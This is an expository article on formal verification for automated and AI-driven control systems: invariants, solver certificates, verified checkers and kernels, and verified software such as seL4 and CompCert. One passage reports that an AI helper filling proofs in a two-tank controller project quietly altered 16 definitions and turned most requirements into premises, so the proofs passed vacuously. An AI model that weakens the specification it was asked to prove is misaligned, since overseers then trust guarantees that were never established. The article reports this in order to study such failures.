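# Formal verification and certified decision procedures for AI-driven operational systems

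## What a formal guarantee says about an automated system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets a written requirement in every case the model allows. Chip makers and software companies, including Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, already use it on critical components (Wing, *Trustworthy AI*, 2020). The method is appealing for machines that act without a person approving each step, such as train controllers, autopilots and software agents, because nobody can catch a wrong action before it happens.

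A formal guarantee is always conditional. It has the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds". Wing writes it as

E, M ⊨ P

which reads "in environment E, the system M satisfies the property P". M is the system model, a mathematical description of the program or machine. E is the environment model, the description of the world in which the machine will act. For a device driver that means the operating system, and for a self-driving car it means traffic, roads and pedestrians. P is the specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The sign ⊨ asserts that P holds, and the remaining part of the guarantee, the proof, is the argument that it does.

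People write E, M and P, and the proof does not check that they wrote the right ones. Wing concedes that verification starts by assuming E and P are correct, though engineers may have to revise either along the way. The environment model tends to give the most trouble. Ordinary software runs on a fixed and known machine, but robots act in surroundings that their designers know only in part. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats this as perhaps the most important difference between the two kinds of verification. According to *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022), a faithful model of the environment may be impossible to provide in some settings. The usual remedy is an over-approximation, a model that contains every behaviour the environment can show and possibly others. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016)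 doubt that this works for a car in rush-hour traffic, because the model would include so many impossible behaviours that spurious error reports would overwhelm engineers.

### A tank and its proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses a water tank as an example simple enough to verify on paper. The tank holds at most m litres. A digital controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds. After each measurement, it adjusts the inlet and outlet to set a net flow of f litres per second, which is positive when the tank is filling. The specification is that 0 ≤ x ≤ m at all times.

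The controller may choose any flow that satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

The lower limit is −1 because the outlet can drain at most one litre per second. The upper limit is the room left in the tank divided by the longest possible wait until the next measurement. For example, suppose the tank holds 100 litres and the wait is at most 10 seconds. At 95 litres, the controller may choose at most half a litre per second, which adds no more than 5 litres before the next measurement.

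The proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step of the system preserves. Here the specification itself can serve as the invariant.

1. At the start, the level lies between 0 and m. This is an assumption.
2. Suppose the level is x, between 0 and m, when the controller measures it. After t seconds, with t ≤ ε, the level is x + f·t. If f is zero or negative, the level has not risen and is still at most m. If f is positive, then f·t ≤ f·ε ≤ m − x, so the level is at most x + (m − x) = m. It cannot fall below 0, because an empty tank has nothing left to drain.

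A step that begins within the bounds stays within them, so the level stays within them however many steps the system takes. This short proof covers every starting level and every pattern of timing, for a run of any length. It also covers flows that the pipes cannot deliver. For example, the rule permits 10 litres per second when the tank is empty, although Mitsch and Platzer's inlet supplies at most 1. This is another case of over-approximation, which does no harm here.

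A cruder controller might open the inlet fully, at 1 litre per second, whenever the level is below 100 litres and shut it otherwise, while the outlet stays closed. A tester fills the tank to levels from 0 to 100 litres in steps of 10, lets the controller measure exactly every 10 seconds, and sees no overflow in eleven trials. From 90 litres the level reaches exactly 100 and the inlet shuts, but from 91 it reaches 101. Anyone who tries to prove this controller correct finds the fault at once, because the proof requires x + 10 to be at most 100 whenever the level x is below 100, which is false. The level of 91 litres is a counterexample, a case in which the property fails, and engineers can use it to repair the design.

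More testing would have found that fault, but testing is less effective when several processes run at once. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, observes that such processes can interleave their steps in too many ways to test exhaustively. His example closely resembles the tank. One process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, another takes them out, and the number n in the buffer must always satisfy 0 ≤ n ≤ b. He proves that it does with the same two checks: that the initial state meets the condition, and that every step from a state that meets it leads to another that does.

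An inductive invariant must still hold after a step from every state that satisfies it, including states the system cannot reach, as Lamport (2024) explains in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. If the crude controller starts with an empty tank and measures exactly every 10 seconds, the level goes 0, 10, 20, and so on up to 100, and stays there, so the tank never overflows. Yet the condition "x is at most 100" is not an inductive invariant, because a step from 91 litres breaks it, even though this controller never measures a level of 91. Proving the crude controller correct under exact timing requires the stronger condition that the level at every measurement is a multiple of ten and at most 100. In Lamport's view, understanding why an algorithm is correct requires knowing its inductive invariant.

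### Assumptions hidden in the notation

Mitsch and Platzer state two premises explicitly: the level starts within its bounds, and ε is positive. Other assumptions are implicit in the notation. The symbol x stands for both the water in the tank and the number the controller receives, so the model assumes that every reading is correct. If the sensor reads e litres too low, the controller may choose a flow of up to (m − x + e)/ε, where x is the true level, and the level can reach m + e. For example, if the 100-litre tank holds 96 litres but the sensor reads 90, the controller may add 1 litre per second and exceed the tank's capacity by 6 litres after ten seconds.

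A stuck valve also voids the result. In the model, the water level changes at exactly the rate the controller chose. If the inlet jams open at 1 litre per second with 95 litres in the tank and the outlet closed, the water reaches the brim in five seconds, whatever the controller commands. In a similar demonstration, INTO-CPS Association's *Water Tank Fault Injection with NuRV Runtime Monitor*, the outlet of a simulated tank is kept closed from time 12 to time 20, and the level rises past its intended maximum.

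The proof is correct in either case, but it covers only a tank with an exact sensor and valves that operate as commanded. For a system that does not fit the model, Mitsch and Platzer write, "all bets are off". They admit that their equation omits the effect of the water level on the flow.

Engineers can often repair such a gap by stating the assumption explicitly and proving the result again. If the sensor errs by at most e litres, replacing m with m − e in the controller's rule restores the guarantee. The new theorem depends on that error bound, which somebody has to establish by measuring sensors. The model can also include faults. Zacco lists failure modes alongside the normal behaviour in a small tank model with two valves. Another option is runtime assurance, which checks each action during operation and hands control to a trusted fallback when a check fails.

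### Safety and liveness

A controller that keeps the inlet shut satisfies everything proved so far, because a tank that stays empty never overflows. An owner who wants water must also require the controller to let water in.

Lamport's 1977 paper distinguished safety properties from liveness properties, and the best-known wording comes from Owicki and Lamport (1982). A safety property states that "something bad never happens", such as "the tank never overflows". A liveness property states that "something good eventually does happen", such as "the tank eventually holds 50 litres". An overflow happens at a definite moment, so a finite log can prove it, but no finite log can prove that the level will never reach 50 litres, since it might do so later. Adding a deadline, as in "50 litres within ten minutes", turns the liveness property into a safety property, because a ten-minute log is enough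 to prove a failure. In his retrospective, Lamport credits Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider with proving in 1985 that every correctness property of a single run is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

The technical meaning of "safety" differs from the everyday one. A ventilator that kills its patient by no longer delivering air may violate a liveness property but no safety property.

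### Programs that find and check proofs

The tank proof fits on a page, but proofs about real software are longer, so people rely on verifiers, which are programs that search for proofs or check them. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a program that answers "don't know" to everything is sound. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no verifier can be both sound and complete for programs in general. Designers who want a guarantee therefore keep soundness and either leave some questions unanswered or restrict the systems they accept.

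Model checking explores every state that a model can reach and returns the path to a bad state if there is one. With exact timing, the tank can be at only eleven levels when the crude controller measures it, and a model checker would visit all eleven and find no overflow. If the model also allowed a measurement after 5 seconds, the checker would return a path from the empty tank through 90 and 95 litres to 105.

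Theorem proving derives the property from axioms by rules of inference, usually with a person supplying the main ideas and software checking each step. It can handle infinitely many states and can use symbols such as m and ε in place of numbers. *Differential Hoare Logics and Refinement Calculi for Hybrid Systems with Isabelle/HOL* (2019) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to apply this method to a pump that switches on and off to keep a tank's level between two limits.

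Abstract interpretation runs a program on coarse descriptions of its data, such as intervals, that always over-approximate the real values. It is automatic but can raise false alarms. An interval analysis of the crude controller does not record that the levels are multiples of ten. It computes a range of 0 to 100, adds 10 for the next step, and reports a possible overflow that exact timing rules out. An analysis that also tracked the remainder on division by ten would raise no alarm.

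All of these methods are difficult to apply to large systems. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, states that formal verification offers a formal guarantee that testing and simulation do not, but scales badly.

The trusted base is everything unproved that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. It includes the software that accepts proofs. Isabelle keeps this software small by letting any program search for a proof but only a compact kernel accept one. The trusted base also includes the models and the specification, and a small kernel does not protect against errors in them.

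Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, describe their attempt to verify the controller of a pump-fed pair of tanks. They started from an outline with ten unfinished proofs and used ChatGPT to look for the missing arguments. The work grew into sixteen files that Isabelle accepted without a gap. When they compared the result with the outline, they found that 16 of the 100 original definitions and statements had changed in substance. One edit had turned "below the brim" into "at or below the brim". The main theorem was supposed to conclude that the controller meets four requirements: no overflow, settling within a bounded time after the target changes, stable tracking of the target, and availability. All of these except no overflow had become premises of the theorem.

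Isabelle had made no error, since "if A, then A" is a valid theorem. The team rebuilt the proofs with a tool that rejects edits outside an agreed region and completed all ten. They still have to show that runs of the modelled plant and controller satisfy the conditions from which the four requirements follow. This is one project, and no outsider has judged whether the sixteen changes were classified correctly, but the same failure could happen wherever a helper is allowed to edit the statement to be proved as well as the proof.

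### Two terms with two meanings

In logic, a decision procedure is an algorithm that always terminates with a correct yes or no for every question in a given logical language. Seshia and colleagues use the term this way when they ask for models and specifications written in languages that have such algorithms. In *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025), the questions are whether certain formulas about a tank with an overflow mark have solutions. The formulas describe a violation at the start or during the flow, and "the level is at or below the mark" is an inductive invariant exactly when none of them has a solution. Outside logic, people also use "decision procedure" for the routine by which a machine picks its next action. "Decision logic" is a clearer name for that routine, and the tank's rule for choosing f is a simple example.

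"Certified" is just as ambiguous. *Implementing Certified Programming Language Tools in Dependent Type Theory* (Chlipala, 2007) uses "certified programming" to mean developing software together with machine-checked formal proofs of its correctness. The underlying idea is the certificate, a record that lets a simpler program check an answer. Chlipala's textbook *Certified Programming with Dependent Types* describes this meaning as unrelated to government rules for engineered systems, where an aircraft is certified when an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves it. A system can have either kind of certification without the other. *Science of Safe AI* uses the word both ways within a few paragraphs, for mathematical methods that bound a neural network's errors and for approval by regulators.

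### The loop of an AI-driven system

An AI-driven operational system runs through the same cycle as the tank controller, with more machinery at each stage:

surroundings → sensing → state estimate → decision logic → actuation → surroundings

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report by specialists in verification and robotics, describes an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. The vehicle senses with sonar, and neural networks label the parts of the sonar image. It combines these labels with other data to build a model of its surroundings, which is its state estimate. A planner supplies the decision logic, and the controls and motors carry out its choices. The vehicle has no GPS signal and operates in ocean currents that its designers cannot fully predict.

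The tank example used the letter x for both the sensing and the state estimate. In the vehicle, a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, uses the sonar echo to estimate whether a pipe lies ahead. A proof about the planner might establish that the vehicle keeps its distance from obstacles, provided that the estimated positions are accurate to within half a metre and the motors respond as modelled. The proof assumes both conditions, so the evidence for them must come from elsewhere.

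## Decision procedures whose answers can be checked

Whether a decision procedure exists depends on the language used to state the question, and small changes to that language can matter a lot. If the tank from the earlier example holds 100 litres and measurements are exactly 10 seconds apart, the level at the next measurement is x + 10f, which contains only variables multiplied by fixed numbers. In the general proof, the elapsed time t also varies, so the level is x + f·t, which includes a product of two unknowns. Algorithms can settle both kinds of question, but the second kind takes far more computation. If the controller is an arbitrary program, no algorithm can settle every case.

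### What an algorithm can settle

Propositional logic has only variables that are true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". It is decidable because n variables have 2ⁿ combinations of values and a program can try them all. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Deciding whether any combination makes a formula true is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but every known algorithm for the problem takes exponential time on some inputs.

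The algorithms can't try every case for real numbers, so they eliminate variables. For example, "some real x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" is true exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0, a condition that no longer mentions x. Once all the variables are gone, only comparisons between numbers remain. Alfred Tarski published a proof in 1948 that this method works for every statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, including those with "for all" and "there exists".

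| Question | Worst case | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | NP-complete | Often feasible with millions of variables |
| Linear inequalities over the reals that must all hold | Polynomial time | Routine |
| Linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", over reals or integers | NP-complete | Often fast, but hard to predict |
| Linear integer arithmetic with "for all" and "there exists" | At least doubly exponential | Small formulas |
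| Polynomials over the reals with "for all" and "there exists" | Doubly exponential in the number of variables | Often only a handful of variables |
| Polynomial equations over the integers | Undecidable | Partial methods |
| What an arbitrary program does | Undecidable | Partial methods, or help from people |

Doubly exponential growth means something like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. That is about 4 billion at n = 5 and about 2 × 10¹⁹ at n = 6, so one extra variable can make a problem impractical to solve.

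Rice's theorem (1953) accounts for the last row. If a property concerns only what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever outputs the command "open". For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q, discards its output and then outputs "open". The new program outputs "open" exactly when Q finishes, so an algorithm that could decide whether programs output "open" could also decide whether Q finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every Q.

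The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Engineers usually supply the hard part of these proofs themselves, such as an invariant for each loop. The remaining step is to check that each step of the program preserves the invariant, a condition that can often be written as a formula in a decidable language.

### Inside a SAT solver

A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a propositional formula. It takes the formula as a list of clauses, each of which offers alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Here is a formula with four clauses:

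1. p or q
2. p or not q
3. not p or q
4. not p or not q

A modern solver guesses a variable's value, works out what follows, and records a new clause if the guess fails. Suppose it guesses that p is false. Clause 1 then forces q to be true, a step known as unit propagation, and clause 2 fails. The solver traces the failure to the guess, records a new clause 5, which is just "p", and withdraws the guess. Clause 5 makes p true, clause 3 forces q to be true, and clause 4 fails. This second failure doesn't depend on any guess, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

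Learning matters more on large formulas. If a solver has made 40 guesses and the failure depends only on the 3rd and the 40th, the learned clause excludes that pair of values in every later attempt. The solver can also jump back to the 3rd guess without trying other values for the 36 guesses in between.

"Satisfiable" is an easy answer to check, because the solver can print the values and anyone can substitute them. There is nothing comparable to inspect when the answer is "unsatisfiable", and that is the answer verification relies on, since engineers usually ask the solver for a violation and hope that none exists. The remedy is to have the solver log the clauses it learned. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, uses the four clauses above to show such a log in LRAT, a common certificate format. It has two entries:

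- Clause 5: "p", with the hint 1, 2.
- Clause 6: the empty clause, with the hint 5, 3, 4.

To check clause 5, the checker assumes p is false and applies the hinted clauses in order, so it never has to guess or search. Clause 1 forces q to be true and clause 2 then fails, so p follows from the formula. To check clause 6, the empty clause, the checker uses clause 5 to force p and clause 3 to force q, and clause 4 then fails. The empty clause therefore follows from the original clauses, but it contains no alternatives and cannot be true, so the original clauses cannot all hold.

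The older DRAT format lists the clauses without hints, so the checker must find the clauses that justify each step itself. Both formats also allow RAT steps, which add a clause that need not follow from the others but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Suppose the new clause C contains the literal p. For every existing clause D that contains "not p", the checker combines the rest of D with C and tests whether the result follows by propagation. If it always does, any solution that violates C can be changed to satisfy it by switching p to true, because each such D contains another literal that is already true.

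Certificates for propositional logic can be huge. The largest in Philipp's test set is 4.6 gigabytes, and no known format guarantees a short certificate for every unsatisfiable formula.

### Adding arithmetic

Suppose a valve closes at second v and a drain opens at second d. The schedule has three constraints:

- v ≤ 20
- d ≥ 30
- d − v ≤ 8

No schedule satisfies all three constraints. Rewriting the second as −d ≤ −30 and adding the three together gives v − d + d − v = 0 on the left and 20 − 30 + 8 = −2 on the right. Any schedule that met the constraints would therefore make 0 ≤ −2 true. The certificate consists of the weights (1, 1, 1), and checking it takes one addition.

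Farkas' lemma, from 1902, guarantees that such weights always exist. For constraints of the form aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ over the real numbers, there is no solution exactly when some non-negative weights λᵢ give

Σ λᵢaᵢ = 0 and Σ λᵢbᵢ < 0.

If the first constraint read 2v ≤ 40, its weight would be ½ instead of 1. An algorithm can find the weights by eliminating variables and recording which constraints it combined. Here, eliminating v from v ≤ 20 and v ≥ d − 8 gives d ≤ 28, which contradicts d ≥ 30.

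The lemma covers real numbers only. The equation 2x = 1 has a real solution but no integer one, so certificates for integer problems need an extra rounding rule. That rule turns 2x ≤ 1 into x ≤ 0 and 2x ≥ 1 into x ≥ 1.

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver combines a SAT solver with theory solvers for arithmetic, arrays and other data. Suppose the plant's owner relaxes the schedule, so that the drain must open within 8 seconds of the valve closing unless the valve closes at second 25 or later. If the valve closes at second v and the drain opens at second d, the constraints are A (v ≤ 20), B (d ≥ 30), C (d − v ≤ 8) and E (v ≥ 25). The solver must check whether any values of v and d satisfy A, B, and "C or E".

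The SAT solver treats the four letters as plain true-or-false variables. It sets A and B to true and guesses C. The arithmetic solver receives the three inequalities, finds the weights (1, 1, 1), and returns the clause "not A or not B or not C". This clause rules out C, so the SAT solver sets E to true. The arithmetic solver then finds that v ≤ 20 contradicts v ≥ 25 and returns "not A or not E". No guesses remain. The complete certificate has six lines:

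1. A (given)
2. B (given)
3. C or E (given)
4. not A or not B or not C (weights 1, 1, 1)
5. not A or not E (weights 1, 1)
6. the empty clause (hint 1, 2, 4, 3, 5)

A checker verifies lines 4 and 5 by addition and line 6 by propagation. Philipp's AI agents extended Z3, a widely used SMT solver, to write similar certificates, with further rules for equalities, rounding and quantifiers. If Z3 cannot justify a step, it records a "hole", which always fails the check. RAT steps are unsound once the letters stand for inequalities, because switching "v ≤ 20" from false to true may contradict what the other constraints imply about v. The format therefore leaves out RAT steps.

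### Wrong answers and faulty checkers

SMT solvers are large programs that change often, and testers keep finding bugs in them. *Once4All* (2025) used a language model to write programs that generate test formulas, then ran the formulas on Z3 and cvc5, another major solver. It found four soundness bugs and six bugs in which the solver printed an invalid model. Three of the Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) spent six months testing solvers, compilers and other tools, and reported 20 bugs each in Z3 and cvc5. In one of these bugs, Z3 reported that a formula containing a cosine was satisfiable and printed values that do not satisfy it.

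Substituting the solver's values into the formula exposes a wrong "satisfiable". A wrong "unsatisfiable" is more dangerous because it amounts to a false proof. Philipp reports soundness defects in five solvers. In one example, a set B contains 0, all its members lie in {0, 1, 2, 3}, and the union of B with itself has four members. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these constraints, yet Z3 in its default configuration returns "unsatisfiable".

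These counts are not error rates, because the testers searched for unusual formulas. Philipp notes that none of the SMT solver defects he found affects the queries his own project certifies. Still, the defects show that many years of heavy use do not guarantee that a solver's answers are correct.

Checkers have bugs too. Philipp found defects in three, including drat-trim, which checks DRAT proofs. It reads a number with a leading zero as octal, so if "not x₁₀" is written as −010, drat-trim reads it as −8, or "not x₈". It can therefore accept a one-line refutation of the clauses "x₈" and "not x₁₀", even though both can be satisfied together. Another checker, lrat-check, accepts an empty clause with no hints.

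Sundance, a new solver that produces proofs, has a defect that no proof checker could catch by looking at the proof alone. It ignores the commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. If the only contradiction involves a withdrawn assumption, Sundance answers "unsatisfiable" and emits a valid proof of a different problem from the one the user posed. Philipp's remedy is for the checker to read the original input and accept only assumptions that are still in force.

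### Verified checkers and what they cost

An LRAT checker does no searching, so it is small enough to verify formally. Philipp's checker is a Rust program with a machine-checked theorem that if the program accepts, the input file encodes a formula and that formula is unsatisfiable. In an early version, the theorem did not cover the printed verdict, so someone could swap the program's two exit calls, making it print "verified" for every rejected proof, and it would still pass verification. Philipp then extended the theorem to cover the choice of exit call, but the code that prints the verdict is still trusted without proof.

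He proved his checker with Verus, a Rust verifier that relies on Z3, which created a risk of circularity. To reduce that risk, he had Z3 produce certificates for all 3,726 queries that Verus sent while verifying his three checkers and 17 example packages. Two separately written checkers, one of them generated from a proof in Isabelle, accepted 3,710 of them. A separate chain handled the other 16.

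Checking all of this took 1,345 seconds, slightly less than the 1,405 seconds Verus itself needed. The times varied widely. For one checker, Verus took 75 seconds and checking the certificates took 545, while for another, the check was faster than the original run. Producing proofs can also take little extra time. Logging them in clingo, a solver for a related kind of logic program, raised its running time by about 16 percent.

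Verifying a checker need not slow it down. On large proofs, Philipp's LRAT checker matches the speed of a fast unverified one on a single thread and runs about eight times faster than cake_lpr, an earlier verified checker. Cake_lpr offers a stronger guarantee because its proof covers the machine code, whereas Philipp's checker relies on the Rust compiler being correct. All his timings come from one laptop that was doing other work, and the queries come from code that his certificate format was designed to handle. The timings show that routine checking is practical for some real workloads, but other programs may need rules the format lacks.

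### The kernels of Isabelle and Lean

Proof assistants apply the same division of labour to mathematics in general. Isabelle enforces it with a protected data type called "theorem". Only the kernel's functions can create a value of that type, so a search program has to call the kernel for each inference.

Lean instead represents a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as a term of that type. A large front end turns what a person or an AI model writes into such a term, and a small kernel checks that the term has the right type. Because the proof is a term, users can export it to a file and recheck it with a different program.

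According to Lean's developers, Leonardo de Moura started the project in 2013 after finding that small edits to a program could break the proofs of Z3, the SMT solver he had created. He wanted to combine automation with proofs that people guide. Lean's newer automation borrows methods from SMT solvers but outputs ordinary proof terms for Lean's kernel to check.

A kernel can also have bugs, so several people have written their own. If two kernels disagree, at least one of them has a bug. The reference kernel is in C++, nanoda is in Rust, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes one written in Lean itself, which makes it possible to verify that kernel with Lean.

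### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that he published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional proof, which he said would be too long for any human to check.

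A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement from the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. It applies four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out on his blog eight days before the announcement, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. The tests are whether the formal statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a flaw in Lean.

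For the last of these, volunteers exported the proof to an inert file, so that malicious code in the Lean sources could not interfere, and ran several checkers on it. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his own checks. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the log shows that a rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file exactly, and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Xataka adds that the checker Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

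Confidence in this result therefore depends on the checkers and the formal statement, so nobody has to trust Claude or Alpöge's understanding of the argument. But a kernel can't check whether a formal statement is the one people meant, and would accept a proof of 1 = 1 for a theorem named "Riemann hypothesis".

People had to settle that question, and here they were well placed to do so. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib well before the proof existed, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version. The statement is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part ½. Mathlib also excludes the point 1, where the zeta function has no value, because a function in Lean must return something everywhere. Volunteers put the statement in a separate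 file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Sutherland also tested whether he could use the proof to derive other claims known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

Specifications for automated systems rarely get such scrutiny. They tend to be new and longer than one sentence, and the team that needs the proof often writes them. Comparing statements by machine still helps. It would have flagged the altered definitions in the two-tank project by Woodcock and colleagues, but it cannot show that the original outline described what the plant's owner wanted.

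Mathematicians have largely accepted that the proof is correct, but formal recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution and, by early December 2026, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). The institute requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge himself does not yet understand every argument in the proof, and researchers are trying to turn the code into explanations that specialists can follow.

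## Proving the software that carries out decisions

The tank's rule for choosing a flow is a single inequality. In a real plant, a program computes the flow, a compiler turns that program into machine code, and an operating system runs it. A mistake at any of these levels can open the wrong valve even though the proof about the rule is still valid.

Refinement is the standard way to carry a proof down through the levels. A system C refines a more abstract system A if A allows everything that C can do:

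behaviours of C ⊆ behaviours of A

If none of A's behaviours overflows the tank, then none of C's does. Refinements also chain, so if the binary refines the source code, the source code refines the design, and the design refines the specification, then the binary refines the specification.

### From the rule to the machine code

Take the 100-litre tank again, with at most 10 seconds between measurements. The controller might have four levels:

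1. Specification: choose any flow f with −1 ≤ f ≤ (100 − x)/10.
2. Design: only fill and never drain, so f is at least 0, at most 1 and at most (100 − x)/10.
3. Source code: compute the largest flow the design permits, then round it down to a tenth of a litre per second, because the valve accepts only such steps.
4. Binary: the processor instructions for that computation.

Each level narrows the choices that the level above leaves open. At 95.4 litres the limit is 0.46. Rounding down gives 0.4, and the volume ten seconds later is 99.4 litres. If the programmer had rounded to the nearest tenth instead, the result would be 0.5 and the volume would reach 100.4 litres. A proof of the rule alone would miss this fault, but an attempt to prove that the code refines the design would expose it.

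The proof usually works by simulation. An engineer defines a relation that links states of the lower level to states of the upper one, such as "the stored integer n stands for a flow of n/10 litres per second". The two levels must start in linked states. Whenever the lower level takes a step from a linked state, the upper level must have a permitted step that leaves the two levels in linked states again. An invariant proof likewise checks the starting state and then each possible step.

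Refinement does not preserve everything an owner might want. The useless controller that keeps the inlet shut is also a valid refinement. Refinement can also fail to preserve secrecy. If a specification lets a program print any eight characters, it allows a program that prints the user's eight-character password. Secrecy therefore needs either its own proof at the lower level or a specification without that freedom.

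### Four proofs in use

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory, processor time and communication between programs. Klein and colleagues (2009) used Isabelle to prove that its C code does only what an abstract specification allows, with an executable design as the level in between. It follows that the code never overruns a buffer or follows a null pointer, and that every call to the kernel returns. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took some 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Along the way the team found 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which had turned up in testing, early use or static analysis.

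The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of hand-written assembly were correct. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) later removed the need to trust the compiler by translating the binary back into logic and using SMT solvers to show that its functions match the C code. The guarantee then depended on those solvers instead.

Xavier Leroy's CompCert, a C compiler, addresses the compiler problem with a single proof, machine-checked in Coq (a proof assistant since renamed Rocq). The proof covers every source program to which C assigns a meaning. If CompCert compiles such a program, every observable behaviour of the output is one that the source allows. The proof does not cover a program that reads past the end of an array, because C gives that program no defined meaning.

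Leroy (2009) put the work at about 42,000 lines of Coq and three person-years, and later versions roughly doubled both. In one part of the compiler, as with solver certificates, an unverified program proposes a result and a verified checker rejects it if it is wrong. Here the result is an assignment of values to processor registers. The trusted base includes the assembler, the linker, and the formal definitions of C and the target processor's assembly language. In the early versions it also included the parser and other parts of the front end.

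Paris Metro line 14 has run without drivers since 1998. Matra Transport developed its control software using the B method, in which engineers write an abstract model and refine it until it resembles a program. At each step, a tool lists the statements they must prove, called proof obligations. The proofs covered the safety-critical software, which among other things keeps trains apart. Abrial (2007) gives the size as 115,000 lines of B, which a translator turned into 86,000 lines of Ada. Software proved all but 8.1 percent of the 27,800 proof obligations, and people needed 7.1 person-months to prove the rest. That figure excludes the work of writing the models.

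The trusted base of line 14 contained the translation to Ada, the hardware, and the analysis that produced the safety requirements. To catch hardware faults, the trains used a coded processor, which attaches check codes to its data so that corrupted values can be detected. According to Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre (2007), the software was still at version 1.0 nine years after the line opened, and nobody had found a bug in it.

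DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up its HACMS programme to find out whether such methods hold up against attackers. The programme ran for three eighteen-month phases and involved several companies and universities. One of its vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The engineers put seL4 on the mission computer to keep its programs apart, and they generated other code from languages that exclude memory errors by design. The proved property was isolation, meaning that an attacker who controls one program can interfere with the others only through permitted channels, and no theorem covered the helicopter as a whole.

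Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe how a hired "red team" of attackers tested this. The engineers gave the attackers control, from the start, of a Linux system on the mission computer that handled the camera. The attackers could crash it but could not break out of it or disturb the flight. This is strong evidence for the architecture, though it comes from one team with limited time. The trusted base included the hardware and the configuration that determined which programs could communicate. Isolation also does not protect against a false satellite-navigation signal, because the signal reaches the flight software through a permitted channel.

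### Where the bugs were

Researchers who looked for bugs in verified software found them almost entirely in what the proofs did not cover. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs with a defined meaning. They compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point.

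Testing at first found errors in CompCert too. Some were in the unverified front end, and Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover more of it. In another case, a program needed a very large block of memory for its local variables, and CompCert emitted a PowerPC instruction with a number too big for its 16-bit field. The formal description of the processor did not include this limit, so the proof did not rule out the error. In this case the assembler rejected the instruction. Six processor-years of testing found no bugs in the verified middle of the compiler, the part where other compilers had many.

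Fonseca and colleagues (2017) studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. Using code review and testing, they found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, disk or clients | 11 | The network delivered a packet twice, which the proof had assumed could not happen |
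| Specification | 3 | Nothing required the servers to execute each client request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 2 | An incorrect program could pass as verified |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found no bugs in the protocols, which are the hard part of such systems and the part the proofs covered. Most of the bugs were in a small amount of code at the boundary between the verified code and the rest of the system, so testing is most useful there. The sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes. But a train controller or a robot has a much larger boundary than a database server, because it also has sensors and motors.

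### Signal's encryption in machine code

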